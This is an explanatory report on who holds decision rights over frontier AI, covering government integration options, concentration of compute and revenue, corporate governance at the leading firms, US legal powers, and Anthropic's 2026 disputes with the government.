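# Private AI Companies and the State: Who Should Control Decisions About Frontier AI

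## What does it mean to join AI companies to the state?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Private firms build nearly all of them. These frontier companies, which also include Meta and xAI, decide how to train and test each model, when to release it and what customers may do with it. Governments mostly left those choices to the companies while the models were chatbots. They are less willing to do so now that a model can do some of the work of finding security holes in software better than people can, because both intelligence agencies and criminals can use that skill.

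Nationalization, the usual word for a state taking charge of an industry, fits this case poorly because it suggests a single event. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum and focuses on who holds the decision rights. A decision right is the authority to settle a given matter, such as whether a model goes on sale, regardless of who owns the company. Integration is any arrangement that gives the state a standing share in a frontier company's decisions, resources or ownership. It includes an agency testing every new model before public release, but not a ministry buying chatbot subscriptions.

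### The decisions in a model's life

In the United States the company makes nearly all the important decisions about a model, though seldom entirely alone.

| Decision | Who usually settles it | Where the state comes in |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power to use | Company leaders, within what investors, chipmakers and cloud providers will supply | Permits, electricity, rules on chips |
| What to train for | Company researchers and executives | Contracts for military or intelligence work |
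| How to test | The company, with outsiders it invites | Voluntary tests by government institutes |
| Whether to release | The company | Consultation before launch, orders in an emergency |
| Who gets access | The company and the cloud providers that host the model | Export controls |
| Which military and police uses to allow | The company's terms of use, as contracts modify them | Bargaining power as a customer |
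| When to stop | The company | Emergency orders, with no settled procedure |

Outsiders can test a model extensively without gaining any right to decide whether it is released. Anthropic kept the decision to launch its model Fable 5 in 2026, but first had the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff attack the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

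Release is also rarely a yes-or-no decision. Anthropic withheld its stronger Mythos model from the general public but gave access to a select group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. A company can also use a model internally before releasing it to anyone. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats this internal deployment as a separate governance issue. This matters because a state whose only power is over public release cannot control a system that the company never releases.

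Companies and the state have clashed most openly over military use. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons led to a confrontation with the Pentagon in early 2026. The role of cloud providers is easier to overlook. Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way of misusing Fable 5, and the Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" because they host the models and can spot problems early.

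### Owning without controlling, controlling without owning

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for 9.9 percent of its shares. Intel says the stake is passive. The government gets no board seat or special right to information, and it promises to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. On ordinary business, it therefore has less say than a private investor with the same shares, who could vote them freely. A warrant also lets the government buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips.

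Ten months later the government took the opposite route with Anthropic, a company in which it held no stake. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards, and said that other public models could do what the jailbreak demonstration showed. By 30 June the Commerce Department had reviewed the matter and lifted the restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic holds that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process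 grounded in technical facts, and it complained that this order did not come from such a process.

A golden share, a special share whose powers far exceed its value, comes close to control without ownership. The US government obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel. The share lets the government appoint an independent director and refuse consent on specific matters, including cuts in promised investment, according to PBS's *Nippon Steel finalizes $15 billion buyout of U.S. Steel*. Officials described it to The Spokesman-Review as "noneconomic", meaning that it pays no dividends and doesn't change the other shareholders' stakes. Specialists who spoke to S&P Global disagreed about whether this was ownership. One said that the government "literally owns equity, even if it's nominal", while another saw the share only as a way to get the director. Aaron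 Bartnick, who worked on reviews of foreign investment under President Biden, asked why the government needed equity when the governance rights alone might have been enough. The same question applies to AI, because a government can get a say over releases without owning shares. Shares matter mainly if it also wants part of the profits.

### Rule by experts, in the company or in the state

Technocratic governance is rule by people chosen for technical expertise and not by election. With frontier AI, these experts may work for companies, as when researchers and executives settle questions that affect far more people than their customers. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) lists the influence of "unelected technology executives" among the public's worries. The experts may also work for the state, as when evaluators in a standards institute or analysts in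 an intelligence agency settle the same questions. Company experts answer to boards, investors and the law, while state experts answer to ministers, courts and legislatures, though secrecy can considerably weaken the accountability of state experts.

The state can gain a say in a company's decisions without bringing in experts. S&P Global reported that, under the U.S. Steel agreement, certain company actions need written consent from Donald Trump, or someone he picks, for as long as he is president. This is political control, and it requires no technical knowledge. When assessing any arrangement, it therefore helps to ask both whether the company or the state has the final say and whether the person who has it is a specialist, an owner or a politician.

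### From reporting to takeover

The lightest form of integration is reporting, in which the company tells the state what it is doing. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the order as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. The Trump administration revoked the order.

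Testing goes further, because officials examine the model themselves instead of reading the company's account. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models from companies that volunteer, and a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary 30-day period of government access before release. Conditions on release let the state refuse a release or allow it subject to terms such as a licence, a list of trusted users, monitoring, or a ban on publishing the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work). The order against Fable 5 was such a condition, although it came after the launch.

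Joining companies to the state can also involve priority access and classified work. The state gets early access to models or its own versions of them, company staff obtain security clearances, and the government may get priority use of computing capacity in a crisis. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a bargain that could sustain such a partnership, in which companies let officials see the systems they use internally in return for privileged access to state resources. The paper also recommends telling the general public little about those systems, so closer ties between company and state can leave everyone else knowing less. One reason for the recommendation is to avoid race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work in order to be first.

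Shared ownership ranges from a passive stake, like the US government's in Intel, to a majority of the votes, which it acquired in General Motors in 2009. Kalash writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. A single project is one state-led or state-backed effort that replaces competing companies in frontier development, and the state need not buy any of them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* examines a version in which the government monopolises the necessary computing power, which effectively bans frontier training anywhere else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments, which would carry out the large training runs in one computing cluster and involve several parties in each decision.

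In the most extreme case, hard nationalization, the state takes ownership or direct command of a company. It could do so for reasons other than security. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail in the financial markets.

This ranking reflects how far company and state have merged as institutions, which is a poor guide to how much the state can command at any given time. The Intel stake is a form of shared ownership, fairly far along the range, but gives the government almost no say, whereas the order against Fable 5 falls much earlier in the range and took a product away from every customer.

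### Does control grow step by step?

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the United States would move along this range gradually and would probably not reach its end. It was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay series *Situational Awareness* forecast a government-run "Manhattan Project for AI". The group started from three premises that few in Washington would dispute: American companies lead the field, their models will affect the balance of military power, and the US government treats technological superiority as a priority. It concluded that the government would take more control as the dangers became visible.

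The group thought a takeover unlikely because it would be so expensive and disruptive. The industry had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding. Google and Meta had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business, and Nvidia, which supplied most of the chips, was worth $3 trillion. The group also thought a takeover unnecessary. It described thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Officials could station liaisons inside a company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at reactors, require approval for large training runs, or insist on seats on the board. By combining levers, a government could meet nearly any security concern and keep full ownership as a last resort. The group called this growing state control over privately owned companies soft nationalization. It predicted this approach but did not recommend it.

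Critics answered that the obstacles would stop only a mildly worried government. If officials came to believe that AI far beyond human ability was close, and that it would decide who held power in the world, they would find a way around the problems of law and compensation. The group replied that politicians would take years to become that alarmed and would try the levers in the meantime. It added that the state wants control over particular things, such as cyber operations, weapons and China's access to the technology, and that ownership adds little to such control. The Fable 5 order supports the point about ownership. The reply about timing is weaker, since it holds only if there is no sudden shock. The term is also too broad at the mild end, where it covers reporting duties that many ordinary industries have, as the group conceded.

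The Cairo Review, writing two years later with real cases to hand, keeps the gradual shape. It expects a stage of visibility (reports, evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters), then one of conditional permission, then one of operational integration, with classified development and government priority in the use of hardware. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis strikes. It also names what could speed things up:

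- a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger
- a major training run that officials learn of too late
- military dependence on the models
- a Chinese breakthrough or a similar shock from abroad

The Cairo Review and Convergence Analysis differ on how state control grows. The 2024 Convergence Analysis account describes a government choosing from a set of instruments to suit its aims. The Cairo Review describes companies, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising during the Fable 5 affair, and it expects more control to come from responses to crises than from legislation.

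Events so far fit the general direction of both accounts better than they fit any order of stages. The government cut off a released model while pre-release testing was still voluntary. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, clearly a form of operational integration, while the visibility stage was far from complete. The government has also loosened control at times, by revoking the 2023 reporting rule and by lifting the Fable 5 restrictions within three weeks. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of the kinds of control a state can acquire than as a timetable.

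Whether a state should gather them is a separate question. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects that every major technological revolution brings the same argument for central management. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, see serious danger in both private development and a US national project. They associate lightly regulated private development with corporate racing and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They think a national project could apply safeguards centrally and limit that spread, but would carry a higher risk of war and of lock-in, meaning harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable authoritarian regime. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases, and would prefer to build the international means to halt development.

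The central dispute is whether joining frontier companies to the state would concentrate power dangerously or help competing companies coordinate in ways they cannot alone. Opponents fear that a small group would make decisions nobody else could check or reverse. Supporters worry that without the state's involvement, the companies will keep racing because none will risk slowing down by itself.

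## How concentrated is private control of frontier AI?

A small group of people already makes the main decisions about frontier AI, though its size depends on what one counts. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race". Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), counts four substantial sellers of closed models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the industry's resources, covers five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All five are American-owned. Other developers, the strongest of which are Chinese, are some months behind.

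### Computing power and revenue

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025 it estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

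Together, the five had about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million probably running worldwide. The world total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and assumes that chips go into service three months after sale. If they took six months, the total would fall to 12 million and the five would have about half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, running open-weight models, and systems that choose advertisements and videos.

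Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and depend almost entirely on these big owners. Google alone owns about a quarter of the total, and three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, which also depends on them because four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

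The same company can therefore be a frontier company's supplier, investor and rival. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, compete with it and own shares in it. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier can influence a frontier company even without voting rights. After Amazon warned about Fable 5, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down that model and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

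Revenue is even more concentrated, at least among the younger companies. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, extended over a year) of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. In late November, Parekh put Anthropic's at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. In an earlier count, relayed by MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*, 34 AI startups together had revenue of nearly $80 billion a year. Anthropic had about half of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had most of it. That count leaves out Google and Meta, so it doesn't show the two companies' share of the whole market.

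### Why a lead might widen

Cost is the clearest reason that control of frontier AI is concentrated. A company with a better model earns and raises more money, which it uses to rent more chips and train the next model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's computing bill is growing even faster, about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A newcomer would have to raise comparable sums before it had any customers.

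To illustrate where this could lead, Epoch AI supposes that the top two companies have 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80 percent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry that supplies them. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts that it could keep accelerating unless AI transformed the economy. The money may also run short sooner. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.95 billion, about twelve times that of a year before, but that computing costs still left it with no profit.

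Data probably gives a smaller advantage. OpenAI serves around a billion people and can learn from their use which tasks its models fail at. But rivals can train their models on the answers of a leading model, a practice called distillation, which reduces the leader's advantage.

Expertise also spreads when researchers change companies. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand-delivered soup to researchers he hoped to hire and offered them enormous pay. Rich companies can buy expertise this way, but the hiring also helps companies that are behind, because recruits bring their former employer's know-how. Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up in May 2026.

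AI-assisted research could matter more than any of these. If a company's best model does part of its researchers' work, the next model arrives sooner and does a larger part. Rivals see none of this until the company releases something. Whether the lead compounds depends on what limits research. If good ideas are scarce, a few months' head start with automated researchers could become a very long one. If experiments are the bottleneck, automated researchers will have to wait for chips, as people do. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, which is some evidence for the second case. Such a bottleneck would restrain a runaway lead, but it would also favour whoever has the most chips.

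### Who can remove the chief executive or stop a release?

| Company | Removing the chief executive | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The board, with four directors chosen by a trust and three by the founders | Management, under the board's supervision |
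| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders and replace it | Management, under Zuckerberg |
| Google | The board of its parent, Alphabet, where two founders hold most votes | Management |
| xAI | The board of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Management, under Musk |

Founders have enough votes to control three of the five companies. Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so nobody can remove him against his will. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of Alphabet's votes. Neither is its chief executive, so Sundar Pichai, who holds that job, is easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. None of the three companies has announced an independent body with the right to block a model.

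OpenAI has the most explicit veto. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of it and can appoint or remove every director. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee has this power partly because California's attorney general bargained for it in a memorandum with OpenAI.

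The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides day to day whether a model is safe enough. Overruling him may be awkward because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The agreement may not last. A specialist told Fortune (2026) that they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it should the structure hinder a stock listing.

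Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides control between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees who, Anthropic says, are insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The seven founders normally choose the other three through a single jointly held share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters.

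The listing of 19 November 2026 mainly changed that founders' share. Before then, common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and outside investors elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before.

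Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that new shares cannot dilute the founders' new voting power, and that the founders would keep it even if they gave away 98 percent of their holdings. The power lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of the public shareholders, who otherwise have little say. Amazon and Google hold a separate class of shares that generally carries no votes.

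On paper, the trust could have Dario Amodei removed as chief executive, because the four directors it chooses form a majority of the board. But they have that majority only when all four seats are filled. In October 2026 one was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that a board committee can also reject the trust's choice for one particular seat and put the matter to a staff vote.

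Control over releases is less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a trust that can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They seem to influence the company mainly by picking directors and giving advice. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the release of a dangerous model to go to the board.

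### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors used the strongest of these powers on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote.

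OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but it had no means of keeping the staff, money and computing power the company needed. After the board removed him, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and investors pressed for his return. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

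Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is an imperfect test of a safety veto. An independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concern about the safety of OpenAI's models. Halting one model is also a smaller step than removing a popular leader, so staff might accept it more easily, especially if the board explained its decision better than OpenAI's did.

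Still, Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation would face the same pressures today. Both companies are worth over a trillion dollars, and many employees own shares. A stock market listing may add to the pressure, since halting a release would affect the share price within minutes. Outsiders would struggle to predict what a board would decide. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it is required to publish so little.

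### The case that private control is itself the danger

Critics of private control argue that a few people make decisions that could harm everyone, answer for them mainly to investors or to one another, and know far more about the risks than anyone in a position to object. This argument does not require those people to be wicked.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the largest firms have tilted the AI market in their own favour, partly through their control of infrastructure that others need. The ownership figures support this. Anthropic grew from a small startup into a leading AI company in a few years, using chips rented from Amazon and Google.

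Academic critics add that the companies influence what the public thinks is possible. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Altman and Dario Amodei published in autumn 2024 about a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The essays differ greatly in length and tone, but Barkett found that each man denies being a prophet while predicting the future, presents AGI as the next step in history, concedes some risks while telling a hopeful story, and gives the impression that his own company is needed. Neither essay discusses a slower path or one under different management. Governments also promote grand visions of technology, but voters can remove a government. The study is a close reading of two texts, and Barkett accepts that it cannot establish whether they persuaded readers.

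Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for a special power to block models does not make smaller harms lawful. But it is still odd for a company to draft the test for when regulators can block its models.

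Ackerman is more persuasive on secrecy. Some of the companies' own researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 percent within a decade, and outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or help to inflate share prices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces ratings by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, in which no company scored above a D for planning against existential dangers. Those grades date from summer 2025, and the companies have published a good deal since.

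Just Security argues that a government that declines to regulate frontier AI companies still needs their models, and so remains "at their mercy".

### How far competition answers the case

Frontier AI companies have less freedom than the industry's concentration suggests, because their customers can leave. Parekh's November 2026 comparison scores Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models equally. Anthropic's revenue was far below OpenAI's in 2024 but had overtaken it by 2026. This is probably the best evidence that an early lead need not last, although it shows one well-funded company catching another, not an outsider entering the market.

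Prices have also fallen quickly. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Interconnects describes large savings whenever an open-weight model becomes good enough for a task. But customers still pay a premium for the newest abilities, which the best closed models offer, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

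Open-weight models are the most direct limit on private control, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The best ones trail the best publicly sold closed models by a few months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it at 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from almost ten months for a model released in December 2024.

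The measured lag depends on the test, however. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures may understate the lag.

All these estimates also compare open-weight models with the models companies have chosen to sell. Anthropic has kept its strongest models from the general public, and Parekh writes that insiders at both leading companies fear what their unreleased models can do. If a company used a model internally for three months before launching it, an open-weight model that trailed the launch by four months would trail the internal use by seven. The gap could matter most in the areas where a company holds a model back as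 too dangerous, such as finding security holes, and outsiders have the least to measure in those areas.

Anyone can download a large open-weight model, but having the weights gives them limited power, because running thousands of copies takes chips, and five companies own most of those. How much open-weight models limit American companies also depends heavily on whether Chinese developers keep giving away their best models. And if a downloaded model proves dangerous, nobody can recall it, so reducing concentration by releasing weights also makes it harder for everyone to stop a dangerous model from being used.

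Competition therefore addresses concerns about market power better than those about accountability. It gives customers a choice of supplier, but gives no say to people who never bought the product and would be harmed if it went wrong. Competition may also make it harder for a company's board to halt a model, because the board must expect an equally advanced rival to launch first.

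## What powers does the US government have over an AI company?

No American statute gives any official general authority over frontier AI. When officials want to overrule a company, they use older laws that Congress wrote to speed up arms production, keep technology from rivals or keep saboteurs out of military computers. These laws work better for stopping a company, or cutting it off, than for forcing it to build something.

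| Power | What officials can order | What triggers it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, disclosure of information | A finding that national defence needs it | No power to seize a company, unclear reach over new products |
| Supply-chain risk designation | Removal of a supplier's products from sensitive systems | A written finding of risk | Required procedures, court review |
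| Export controls | A licence before technology reaches a foreign country or person | A listing, or a letter to one company | No control over purely American use, exemption for most published material |
| Emergency economic powers | Frozen property, banned transactions | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | A foreign interest must be involved |
| Secrecy and classification | Limits on who may see information | Expected harm to national security | Mostly covers the government's own information |
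| Purchasing | Contract terms, loss of business | A decision to buy or stop buying | Procurement law, free speech |

### How the powers work

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The government could use this power to order computing time or access to an existing model from an AI company. It is doubtful that it could order a new model, because Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. A company may also reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and an AI company could argue that its usage restrictions are such terms. The act also lets officials demand information, which is how Biden obtained safety-test results in 2023. It once let the president requisition property too, but Congress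 allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a security risk. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering acts by "any person". A company has 60 days to challenge its exclusion under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

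Export controls like the one on Fable 5 can extend to a company's own foreign employees, because the Commerce Department treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, and Congress exempted most such decisions from the usual court review. But export controls generally don't cover anything already public, so they are of little use against open-weight models.

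The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president freeze property or forbid transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Frontier companies have many foreign customers and investors, so such an order could hurt them badly, but it would not let officials manage their domestic business. The act exempts informational materials, such as films and publications. In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok.

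Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, so an AI company can normally publish what it discovers with its own money. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for nuclear weapons, restricting information about their design even when a private person works it out, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI. AI companies mostly come under secrecy rules by choosing to do classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government can grant or withdraw a clearance, and courts seldom interfere.

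The government needs no emergency or special finding to use its purchasing power. It can choose its suppliers and bargain over terms like any large customer. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (now called the Department of War), told his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### Why the president can't simply take over a company

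In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers but answered to Sawyer. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

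Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorised this seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act still had its requisition procedure in 1952, but the government had not followed it, complaining that it was too slow. Black found no authority in the Constitution either, because the president's command of the armed forces does not entitle him to seize private property at home to keep factories working, and his duty to carry out the laws does not allow him to make them.

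Courts now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. He put Truman's seizure in the last category.

A president who sent officials to run OpenAI on his own authority would face much the same objection as Truman did, and would not even have a requisition statute to cite. But *Youngstown* gives a company little protection from an order authorised by statute, and Congress can pass new statutes. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

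The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The clause does not forbid a takeover, but the government would normally have to pay market value, which for OpenAI or Anthropic would be over a trillion dollars. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might also have to pay if it forced a company to hand over its model weights. Courts rarely award compensation when a rule only makes a business less profitable, so the clause restrains regulation much less than it restrains takeovers.

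The First Amendment may protect a company in two ways. Under settled law, officials may not punish a company for criticising them, even by withholding a benefit they could have refused for other reasons. A company could also argue, though less certainly, that forcing it to retrain its model would be compelled speech, because training shapes what the model writes. Federal appeals courts have treated the source code of encryption programs as speech, but they have not settled whether a model's weights or refusals are the company's expression.

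### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Department of War were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

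In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because, he argued, Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave.

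Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

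The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this boycott.

The boycott could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the department as a customer. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that if it also lost its business with military contractors, its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the government's measures.

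Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. His department's case relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used both supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during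 a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed model does not change and that the department tests each new model before using it.

Anthropic lost one claim, which relied on *Youngstown*, because it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers when he told federal agencies to stop using its products. Lin also left the department free to stop buying Claude.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, was less sympathetic from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in April the court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during an active conflict, and refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued.

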